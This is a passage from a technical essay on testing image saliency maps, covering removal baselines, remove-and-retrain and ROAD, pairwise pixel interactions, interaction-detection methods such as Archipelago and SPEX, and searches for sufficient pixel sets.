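A map of single effects has a correlation of 1 for $n=1$, by definition, but −1 for $n=2$, where its sum is largest for the pair whose removal has the smallest effect. The correlation is undefined for the Shapley map because its sums are all the same.

In the original experiments, too, the correlation for single occlusion fell steadily as $n$ grew. The study therefore recommends Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP to anyone interested in interactions between features. But a better correlation for large sets only means that the sums predict joint effects better, and a sum can't show which features interact. The best results came from a shallow network that classified film reviews, where every method had a near-perfect correlation for almost every $n$. The study attributes this to the network nearly adding up the separate effects of the words. A near-perfect correlation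 at every $n$ is thus a sign that interactions are weak, which counts against the claim that the pixels act together.

Scattered random sets also reveal little about objects. If a lane line covers 800 of the 86,400 pixels in a road image, removing a random 1 percent of the pixels removes only about 8 from the line, which remains visible. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids this by removing patches in a closely related test. It also acknowledges that any way of choosing and replacing pixels biases the result, so a score is valid only for the procedure that produced it.

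### When the network responds to the removal itself

All these tests assume that the output changes because the removed pixels carried information, but the network may instead be responding to an unnatural image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. So most of the information was still there, and the first network failed because it had never seen such images.

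The shape of the gap can also affect the classifier's prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp outlines. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings. Other papers use different baselines for the same metrics. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, uses a blurred image for both curves, with an averaging window of 23 pixels for an image of 224 by 224. Published deletion scores are therefore comparable only if the baselines match.

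### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unnatural images by training new networks on them, a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method and replaced the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the average colour. They then trained a network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy, repeating the training five times for each setting. Methods that caused a larger drop in accuracy scored better.

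They illustrated the benefit of retraining with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. In 2018, they found that several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking on photographs.

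ROAR has a fundamental drawback for someone checking a map of an existing network, because it tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose a car steers by the left lane line, and the map correctly highlights that line. If an engineer removes the left line from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to steer by the right line. Its accuracy may hardly fall, so the correct map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant inputs can hide an effect, and they propose measuring at many levels of removal to detect this.

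The opposite error is also possible. Song and colleagues prove this with an image of two independent pixels, where only the first determines the correct class. One map correctly shows which pixel a model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another map always ranks the first pixel highest, regardless of the model, so it contains no information about the model. It still gets a better ROAR score than the correct map.

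### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the gaps. Srinivas and Fleuret, who used ROAR to test FullGrad, noted that the positions of the missing pixels are an additional cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect and gives an example. A network has to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good map highlights the object. Removing the object leaves a gap on the same side, so a retrained network can give the correct answer from the gap alone.

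They express the problem with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class, and the second is what the mask reveals. In the example, both sides are equally likely, so the background reveals nothing and the mask reveals one bit, which is enough to determine the class. If the gap is visible, the last term is zero and the network can use that bit. If the gap is invisible, the last term is one bit and cancels the second term.

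Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), is therefore designed to make the gaps hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus some noise. For example, if a single row has two missing pixels between values of 0.2 and 0.8, making each one the average of its two neighbours gives 0.4 and 0.6. ROAD then tests the original network without retraining, which saves up to 99 percent of the computation and fits the engineer's question better. Interpolation should work well for a thin lane line, which it replaces with something like asphalt. Over a large region, it produces a smooth patch that may still look unnatural.

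Neither method removes the advantage of smooth maps. In a 2026 workshop paper, Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps without using any information about the network. This can't make a map more informative about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score. For a single highlighted set, a more direct solution is to compare it with controls of the same shape, which have the same advantage.

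### How much the baseline matters in practice

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how a poor baseline can hide a real effect. The study used breast scans to test saliency methods on a transformer, a network that divides each image into patches and exchanges information between them through attention. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or blocked them from the attention calculation so that the network had no access to them. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for the two best methods. Grad-CAM weights internal features by their gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention across layers.

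| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Both methods clearly beat the random order with three of the four replacements. With black patches, their confidence intervals overlapped with that of the random order, so an engineer who used only this baseline would conclude that the maps were useless. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so it probably disrupted the network whichever patches it covered.

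Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement is broader than their results support, because the same two methods came first every time and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The study also covers only one network, which classified 57 percent of the test scans correctly. But the comparison with a random order did change greatly with the replacement, and the region reading depends on that comparison. Attention masking is the cleanest way to remove a patch, but it isn't available for convolutional networks such as PilotNet, so anyone using these networks needs to try several baselines.

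Researchers now use these tests routinely. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, combined Grad-CAM maps with deletion and insertion curves and a check with randomised weights. They concluded that their network's predictions depend on the signing hand. The curves are the right kind of evidence for this conclusion because it is about a region. However, some signs differ only in how far one finger bends, and the curves can't show whether the network recognises a sign from the fingers separately or in combination.

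## Measure whether the highlighted pixels depend on one another

To find out whether the highlighted pixels act in combination, an engineer can measure the interaction $I(i,j)$ for pairs of patches. For a whole image, she can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the output and the baselines, and divide the image into equal patches, for example 7 by 7.
2. Run the network on the full image, on the image without each patch, and on the image without each pair of patches.
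3. Calculate $I(i,j)$ for every pair.
4. Take a fixed number of patches with the highest average saliency as the highlighted set.
5. Compare the size of the interactions inside the highlighted set with those of control pairs that have the same area, distance and single effects. Report positive and negative interactions separately, because they can cancel.

The controls are necessary because almost every pair of patches probably interacts a little in a deep network. If the map identifies pixels that act together, the highlighted pairs should interact more than comparable pairs elsewhere.

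### Why the controls must match

Using patches of equal size controls for area. Distance matters because neighbouring patches feed many of the same neurons, and bright patches are usually next to each other. Removing two neighbours also leaves one large gap instead of two small ones, and that gap alone can look like an interaction.

Matching on single effects matters because patches with larger single effects can also interact more strongly. Suppose four patches have weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1, and a network adds up the weights of the patches that are present and squares the total. The output on the full image is 64. Removing a heavy patch lowers it by 39, and removing a light one lowers it by 15. The interaction of any two patches is twice the product of their weights, so it is 18 for the heavy pair and 2 for the light pair. A map that only ranks patches by single effect would highlight the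 heavy pair. It would pass an unmatched test because that pair's interaction is nine times the light pair's, even though the network combines all four patches in the same way.

If two pairs of patches have the same single effects, their interactions can differ only if their joint effects do. The matched test therefore compares the effects of removing both patches in each pair. For example, if a driving model can steer by either of two lane lines, removing just one line has no effect, and neither does removing one patch of sky. Removing both lines changes the steering, while removing both patches of sky doesn't, so a map that highlights the lines correctly scores well on the test.

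Sometimes a map highlights exactly the patches with the largest individual effects. No other pair is then comparable enough to serve as a match, so that image can't show whether the map responds to interactions or only to individual effects.

### What the test costs and what patches hide

The test takes little computing time for patches, but not for pixels or for all subsets. The times below assume a graphics card that processes 1,000 images per second.

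| Measurement | Runs of the network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 49 patches, one at a time and in pairs | 1,226 | 1.2 seconds |
| 49 patches, every subset | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 18,000 years |
| 224 by 224 pixels, pairs only | 1.26 billion | 15 days |

But a test on patches misses interactions among pixels in the same patch, because the interaction of two patches sums the dividends of only the pixel sets with at least one member in each patch. For example, if pixels 1 and 2 of $f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3$ share a patch, the test finds no interaction.

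Interactions between pixels in different patches can also cancel. In the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\min(x_3+x_4,1)$, if pixels 1 and 3 form one patch and pixels 2 and 4 form another, removing either patch lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2. The interaction between the patches is therefore zero, because the positive interaction of pixels 1 and 2 cancels the negative one of pixels 3 and 4.

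Repeating the test with the grid shifted by half a patch, or with smaller patches, will catch some of these cases. Another option is to divide the image with a segmentation program that follows its outlines, as Tsang and colleagues did. Because segments differ in size, the controls must then match in area too.

### Second derivatives and the problem with ReLU

It might seem possible to avoid removals altogether by using derivatives. The second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ measures how much the slope for one pixel changes as another pixel changes, which is an interaction for very small changes. A method called Integrated Hessians extends Integrated Gradients to second derivatives. Applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores gives, for two different pixels and a baseline of 0,

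$$\Gamma_{i,j}=x_ix_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 f(\alpha\beta x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The method dims the image by many different factors $\alpha\beta$, calculates the second derivative each time and takes a weighted average. For the product $x_1x_2$ with both pixels at 1, the result is ¼ for each order of the two pixels, or ½ in total. The interaction $I(1,2)$ is 1, so the method understates it even here, because the other half of the output goes to the terms $\Gamma_{1,1}$ and $\Gamma_{2,2}$.

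ReLU networks cause a worse problem. As the image brightens from black to $(1,1,1)$, the slope of $f$ for pixel 1 is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second. The slope changes only at the kink, so the second derivative is zero everywhere else. Averaging the second derivative over sampled points will therefore almost certainly give zero, although the interaction is 2. Tsang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, say that Integrated Hessians does not apply to ReLU functions, and they give no result for it on their image classifier.

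One remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, which turns the kink into a narrow spike in the second derivative. As the curve approaches ReLU, the exact integral for pixels 1 and 2 approaches ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 for each order. However, evenly spaced samples can easily miss the spike. A gentler curve is easier to sample but results in a different network.

### Archipelago tests two contexts

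Measuring interactions only at the full image misses some cases of redundancy. Suppose any one of three road markings is enough, so the output is $\min(x_1+x_2+x_3,1)$. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Adding markings to the baseline image reveals the redundancy. Adding either of two markings raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding both also gives 1, so their dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

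Tsang and colleagues' method, Archipelago, uses both starting points. With the settings they chose for images, its detector gives a pair the score

$$\bar\omega_{i,j}=\tfrac12\Big(I(i,j)^2+w(\{i,j\})^2\Big)$$

For 49 patches this takes 2,452 runs. Squaring before averaging stops opposite interactions from cancelling. In the network that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present, the two terms are (−1)² and 1², so every pair scores 1, whereas the Shapley interaction index is 0. Squaring also removes the sign, which shows whether two patches need each other or can replace each other, so an engineer should record $I$ and $w$ before squaring them.

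The detector can still miss interactions. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least three of five patches are present. Removing two patches from the full image or adding two to the baseline doesn't change the output, so every pair scores zero, even though a pair can strongly affect the output when one or two other patches are present. Tsang and colleagues assume that effects that appear only in a mixture of real and missing features are unlikely.

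They tested this assumption on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet152, a deep image classifier. The list of strongest pairs changed considerably when they added the baseline context to the full-image context, and much less when they added random mixtures. Part of that stability is automatic, since a third context makes up only a third of the average. The large change at the first step is more useful for testing a saliency map, because it shows that the pairs that interact most in the full image differ from those that interact most in the nearly empty image.

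### Set Attribution measures effects, not interactions

After detecting pairs, Archipelago merges any that share a member. If patch 1 interacts with patch 2 and patch 2 with patch 3, all three end up in one set. It then scores each set $S$ by $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$, the effect of adding the set to a blank image.

Tsang and colleagues justify this score with an axiom they call Set Attribution. If the output is a sum of functions of separate sets of inputs, each set should get the value of its own function. They show that other methods violate the axiom with the example

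$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$$

According to the axiom, pixels 1 and 3 should get $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3+1)$, which is 3 when both are 1. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index both give the pair 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. Tsang and colleagues prove that no baseline makes these indices agree with the axiom for all pixel values. (Strictly, the example breaks the axiom's own condition that each function can reach zero, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$ is never below 1. Dropping the final 1 fixes this.)

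Zero is the correct answer for the interaction reading. With a baseline of 0 and an image of 1, pixels 1 and 3 each add 1 to the output whether or not the other is present. Set Attribution measures how much a set contributes, so a high Set Attribution score supports only the region reading.

The same distinction applies to Archipelago's best image result. Tsang and colleagues compared the top and bottom 10 percent of each method's scores for parts of photographs with human labels for the objects in them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Archipelago reached 0.919, Integrated Gradients 0.786, the Shapley-Taylor index 0.626 and the Shapley interaction index 0.530. Archipelago's scores therefore match human object labels well. But the result doesn't show which method best measures interactions in the network, and an index that leaves out separate effects need not match object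 labels.

### Sampling many contexts

Interactions that appear only in mixtures require more contexts. For a set $T$ of other patches, the interaction of patches $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over all such sets:

$$\sum_{T}\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}}\;\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

The weights for each size of $T$ add up to the same total. To estimate the index, one can draw a size at random from 0 to $n-2$, choose that many other patches at random, calculate $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ from four runs, and average over many draws. With 100 draws for each pair of 49 patches, this takes 470,400 runs. Regression methods need fewer runs because each run provides information about all the pairs. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package with seven algorithms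 for estimating interactions, and exact values for test problems of up to 16 units.

The image tests of these estimators are small because they need exact values for comparison. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) groups a vision transformer's 32-by-32-pixel patches into 16 squares of 96 by 96 pixels. Exact values take 65,536 runs per photograph, compared with 137 for the pairwise test at the full image. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) also describes a version with only 9 squares. Both remove patches inside the transformer instead of painting over them. These tests measure how accurately an algorithm estimates the index, but they can't show much about objects because one sixteenth of a photograph can easily contain a whole face or wheel.

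Because opposite interactions can cancel in the average, anyone who samples contexts should also report how much $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ varies.

### Methods that search for a few strong interactions

Two methods from 2025 look for interactions of any size without testing every set. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output as a sum of positive and negative terms:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

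This is a Fourier transform, and each coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to one set of patches. SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of masked images whose pattern sorts the coefficients into bins and adds up those in the same bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the batch with selected patches switched between present and absent. Each switch reverses the sign of some coefficients, depending on which patches their sets contain.
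3. Read the sequence of signs in each bin like a barcode. An error-correcting code makes it possible to identify the set even when small coefficients disturb some of the signs.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the bins again.

The coefficients convert into the measures needed for the interaction reading:

$$w(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)\qquad I(i,j)=4\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}(-1)^{|T|}F(T)$$

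For the product $x_1x_2$, the coefficients are ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each pixel and ¼ for the pair. Both formulas then correctly give the pair a value of 1.

In Kang and colleagues' main experiments, SPEX takes 27,648 runs for 37 to 92 patches. They judge the result by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the coefficients predict on random masks. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX reached 0.93, while the best method with one score per word reached 0.68. The gap is a useful sign of how much interactions matter overall. But a random mask removes about half the patches, so a high $R^2$ does not guarantee that $I(i,j)$ is accurate near the full image. An engineer should check some of the predicted interactions by removing those pairs from the full image.

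Kang and colleagues also compare a map with measured interactions on the same image. LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images, described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. They divided the photograph into a 6 by 8 grid, removed cells by blurring them, and measured the log probability of that description. The Shapley map marked both the dog and the ball as important. SPEX found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog.

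The log probability was a good choice of output because separate effects on different words of the sentence add up on that scale. The measurement shows only that the patches' effects on the sentence depend on one another, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model understands how the dog and the ball interact. The example is a single illustrative image, but it is a concrete case of a map that marks the important patches without showing which of them need or replace each other.

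*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by about a factor of ten. The method runs the network on random masks, fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit. At the paper's largest setting, 49 patches would take about 2,200 runs, less than twice as many as the pairwise test.

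The image test of ProxySPEX used 50 captioned photographs and CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. Each photograph had 48 patches, which with the words of its caption made 60 to 85 units. ProxySPEX predicted CLIP's output better than a linear model, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Interactions therefore mattered, but they could have been between two patches, two words, or a patch and a word, so the better fit alone isn't evidence that patches interact with each other.

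ProxySPEX works best when big sets with large coefficients have subsets with large coefficients too. In 20 samples from the film reviews and captioned photographs, more than 80 percent of the subsets with one member fewer also had coefficients among the largest. This pattern comes partly from the Fourier transform itself. If four patches have an effect only together, only the set of four has a dividend, but all 16 Fourier coefficients have the same size. The finding therefore doesn't mean that smaller groups have effects of their own. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees performed worse in simulations where the subsets had no coefficients.

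### An experiment for VisualBackProp

The 2016 steering network and its public driving videos would allow a direct test of whether VisualBackProp highlights pixels that depend on one another:

- **Networks:** Train five copies from different random starting weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one network.
- **Images:** Take every fortieth of the 20,000 test frames, which gives 500 images. Divide each into a 20 by 5 grid, with patches of 32 by 27 pixels.
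- **Removal:** Measure the steering angle with each patch and each pair removed, using a blur, the average value and interpolation from the surroundings as baselines.
- **Highlighted set:** Take the 10 patches with the highest average VisualBackProp score, which form 45 pairs.
- **Controls:** Match each highlighted pair to a pair that is not entirely inside the set, with the same distance between its patches and single effects within 0.1 degrees. Report how many pairs have no match.

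Each image takes 5,051 runs per baseline. The whole experiment takes about 38 million runs, or 10.5 hours at 1,000 images per second. The statistic is the average difference

$$D=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\Big(|I(i,j)|-|I(i',j')|\Big)$$

where $M$ contains the highlighted pairs that have a match and $(i',j')$ is the control for $(i,j)$. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole stretches of road. $D$ counts as close to zero if its 95 percent interval lies within a tenth of the controls' average interaction on either side of zero.

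Repeating the calculation for an edge detector and for a map of single effects would show whether VisualBackProp adds anything beyond them. Other maps need few extra runs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes occlusion, Shapley values and RISE as different weighted sums of outputs on masked images, so one set of random masks can be used to estimate both Shapley values and RISE.

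| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $D$ is clearly positive under all three baselines and larger than for the edge detector | VisualBackProp finds pixels that interact more than their influence and position explain, which supports the interaction reading |
| Highlighted pairs interact more than random pairs, but $D$ is close to zero | The map finds influential pixels, and their interactions are no stronger than those of comparable pixels |
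| $D$ is positive but no larger than for the edge detector | The content of road images explains the result, without any information from the network |
| $D$ is clearly negative under all three baselines | The map favours pixels that interact less than comparable ones, which counts against the claim |
| $D$ changes sign with the baseline | The experiment doesn't settle the question |

The second result seems the most likely, because VisualBackProp could not distinguish networks A and B. The same runs also provide the total activation of the last convolutional layer, which would be worth recording. If the highlighted pairs pass the test for this activation but fail it for the steering angle, the reason is probably that VisualBackProp does not use the fully connected layers.

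## Search for sets the map leaves out

Testing pairs in the full image can miss pixels that need each other if the network has a second way of reaching its answer. Suppose a network looks for either of two pairs of pixels:

$$\max\{\min(x_1,x_2),\ \min(x_3,x_4)\}+0.1\,x_1+0.1\,x_3$$

With all pixels at 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1.2. Pixels 1 and 2 alone give 1.1, as do pixels 3 and 4. If the level is 90 percent of the full output, or 1.08, these two pairs are the minimal sufficient sets. Yet the interaction $I(1,2)$ is 0, because pixels 3 and 4 keep the output high when pixel 1 or 2 is missing. The dividend of the pair is 1, which reveals the dependence here, but a pair's dividend would be 0 if each set needed ten patches, so finding sets that large requires searching for whole sets.

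In such a case, a saliency map can mislead by highlighting pixels from different sets. The Shapley values of the four pixels are 0.35, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 highlights pixels 1 and 3, one from each pair. Removing both takes the output to 0, a perfect result in a removal test. But keeping only these two gives an output of 0.2, and an engineer who concluded that they work together would be wrong.

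This can happen whenever a network has several sufficient sets. If adding pixels never lowers the output, removing a set of pixels can take the output below the level only if that set contains at least one pixel from every sufficient set. A map that does well in deletion tests may therefore highlight part of each sufficient set but not all of any one.

Separate maps for sufficiency and necessity, like those of Xuan and colleagues, help only a little. Two sufficient sets would still appear in the same sufficiency map, which wouldn't show which pixels belong to which set.

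### One run can reveal a second set

In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a group at Oregon State University reviews its own work. The group had noticed that in some photographs, including one of a school bus, a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing the patch didn't reduce the network's confidence. The group suspected that the network had several ways to classify these images.

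If the output stays at the level after we remove the highlighted set $H$, the rest of the image is sufficient and must contain a minimal sufficient set that shares no pixel with $H$. A single run of the network can therefore prove that the map left out such a set, although it doesn't show where the set is.

### Structured Attention Graphs

To find these sets, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched 50,000 ImageNet photographs. (The group's later review gives the number as 5,000.) They divided each photograph into 7 by 7 patches and ran VGGNet, an image classifier, with most patches blackened. A set was sufficient if the network's confidence in its original answer stayed at or above 90 percent of its confidence on the full photograph. Their main method was a beam search, which builds up several sets at once:

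1. Take the highest-scoring patches of a saliency map, between 3 and 15 of them, and treat each as a set of one patch.
2. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding one of the 15 highest-scoring patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the extended sets and keep the best ones, as many as there were at the start.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sets reach the 90 percent level.

With 15 sets, each round takes 225 runs, and the search took 28 seconds per photograph on average. Grad-CAM took 3 seconds to produce its map.

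About 80 percent of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image. When Shitole and colleagues used maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS (their own saliency method) to choose the patches, ten were enough for only about 50 percent of the photographs. The search has an advantage because it tests its candidates on the network, but the result still shows that the highest-scoring patches often aren't the smallest set that works.

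The table gives the share of photographs by the number of sets that the widest search found:

| Sufficient sets found | No shared patches | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

Two to five completely separate sets were found in 18 percent of the photographs, and in 31 percent if sets could share one patch. Shitole and colleagues also report averages of about two and five sets per photograph, but these are hard to reconcile with the percentages. The later review uses about 30 percent, which seems safer.

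The true share could be higher, because the saliency map restricts the search. A set of ten patches can contain only patches from the map's top 24, since the search picks each new patch from the 15 highest-ranked patches not yet in the set. An engineer looking for sets that the map leaves out should therefore also search without the map.

However, some of these sets may exist only because probabilities level off near 1. Two patches whose effects simply add on the log-odds scale can each be sufficient at the 90 percent level. Repeating the search on the log-odds would show how many photographs have several sets for this reason alone.

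### What people learn from the graph

Shitole and colleagues present the sets as a structured attention graph. The graph has three sufficient sets at the top, which overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows smaller versions with one more patch deleted at each step, along with the network's confidence for each version. It stops where the confidence falls below 40 percent. The graph shows which patches a set needs and that another set would also be sufficient.

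In a user study, 60 students saw ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions, and predicted which version the network would classify with more confidence. Students with a graph got 8.6 of the ten right on average, compared with 5.4 for students with an I-GOS map and 5.3 with a Grad-CAM map. Guessing would give 5. Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph, and they scored significantly lower when it lacked either the smaller sets or a feature that highlighted patches matching a covered version.

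According to the later review, the study favoured the graph by using images with several sufficient sets. The graph also contains measured outputs for partly covered images, which are very similar to what the students had to predict. The study is still good evidence that a single map isn't enough for people to predict how a network will respond when parts of such an image are missing. Students with the graph took about 70 percent longer.

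### Searching backwards from the full image

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that doesn't need a saliency map. Starting from the full image, it removes pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose loss leaves the output highest, until none are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the output reaches a chosen level. The restored pixels are called a sufficient input subset. The search then masks this subset and repeats the process on the rest of the image, stopping when the remaining pixels no longer bring the output to that level.

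With 49 patches, finding the first set takes 1,225 runs, about as many as the pairwise test. The search can't find overlapping sets, so it may miss some. In a network that computes $\max\{\min(x_1,x_2),\min(x_1,x_3)\}$, for example, masking the first set removes pixel 1, which is also in the second set.

A set from this search can also contain more than one group. Carter and colleagues show that the search returns each group separately if the network takes the maximum of the groups' outputs, but returns all the groups as one set if it takes the minimum. Finding two pixels in the same set therefore doesn't show that the network processes them as a unit.

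They also compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 4, the sets from a convolutional network were mostly short connected strokes, while those from a fully connected network were spread across the digit. Sets from one network were usually not sufficient for the other. A rule that groups adjacent bright pixels might suit the convolutional network but would fail for the fully connected one.

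### Sets that mean nothing to people

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the search to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, three networks needed only 22 to 26 of each image's 1,024 pixels to reach 99 percent confidence. Four people shown the 5 percent of pixels that the search had kept longest named the right class 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class.

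They found the same problem on ImageNet, using a faster version of the search that removes 100 pixels at a time. Inception v3, another image classifier, needed an average of 9 percent of the pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. These pixels were often near the photograph's border. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. The search often removed the most salient pixels first, so a sufficient set can be in a different part of the photograph from the pixels a saliency map highlights.

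The sets are sufficient, because the search ran the network on them. It is less clear that the network relies on them in ordinary photographs, since it was not trained on images with 95 percent of the pixels missing. A search over pixels also has far more chances to find a combination that triggers the network by accident, because there are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 5 percent of 1,024 pixels, compared with 8 billion ways to choose 10 of 49 patches. Such accidents seem more plausible because a ResNet18 network classified 95 percent of its own 5 percent subsets correctly, while a second copy, trained from a different random start, classified only 26 percent of them correctly.

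Carter and colleagues tried to settle the matter by training new networks on the selected pixels alone. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly:

| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
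| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals that hold across the dataset. As with ROAR, however, the positions of the pixels can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the positions of pixels that saliency methods had selected in CIFAR-10 images, and it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats this kind of information leak as a problem for removal tests.

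Another result from Carter and colleagues suggests that their check leaks information. A ResNet20 network trained on the pixels that ResNet18 had selected reached 94.9 percent accuracy, better than ResNet20's 92.5 percent on full images and almost equal to ResNet18's accuracy. It's hard to see how ResNet20 could do better with a twentieth of the pixels unless the choice of pixels revealed ResNet18's prediction. Training a network on the positions of the selected pixels, without their values, would have tested this directly.

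The ImageNet results are weaker still. Inception v3 reached 71.4 percent accuracy when trained on the selected 10 percent of pixels and 64.5 percent on a random 10 percent. The standard network reached 77.2 percent on full images. When the right class only had to be among the network's five best guesses, training on random pixels gave higher accuracy than training on the selected ones, 85.4 percent against 83.7. So retraining doesn't show that networks rely on these strange sets in ordinary photographs.

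### Optimising a single mask

A search can also look for the best set of a fixed size. Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi proposed this in 2019 under the name extremal perturbations. For an area of $a$ pixels, the aim is to find

$$S_a=\arg\max_{|S|=a}\,v(S)$$

Trying every set is impossible, so the method gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and mixes the image with the baseline in that proportion. It then adjusts the mask using the gradient of the output. A penalty holds the area at $a$, and smoothing stops the mask from breaking into isolated pixels. Repeating this for several values of $a$ gives an estimate of the smallest area that reaches the level.

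In the network with two pairs, the best set of two pixels is {1,2} or {3,4}, so this method can find a complete pair where the Shapley map mixes the two pairs. But it returns only one pair, and which one may depend on the starting point. The engineer can look for the other by removing the first pair and running the method again.

Masks with many pixels can also lower the output without fully covering the important features. The Oregon State group found that I-GOS, which searches for a set of pixels whose removal lowers the output, tended to break up these features instead. Their later method, iGOS++, also favors masks that keep the output high when only the masked pixels are visible. This raised the insertion score from 59 to 72 percent at the full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

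iGOS++ also provided a convincing example of a strange set that was real evidence. The group applied it to a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and some of the maps highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image. The network still diagnosed COVID-19 in some patients when only the characters were visible and the chest was blurred. Removing the characters from the data substantially improved the network's accuracy on new images. Changing the data in this way is much better evidence than retraining on selected pixels, because it tests a specific explanation of what the network had learned.

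### What a guarantee of minimality costs

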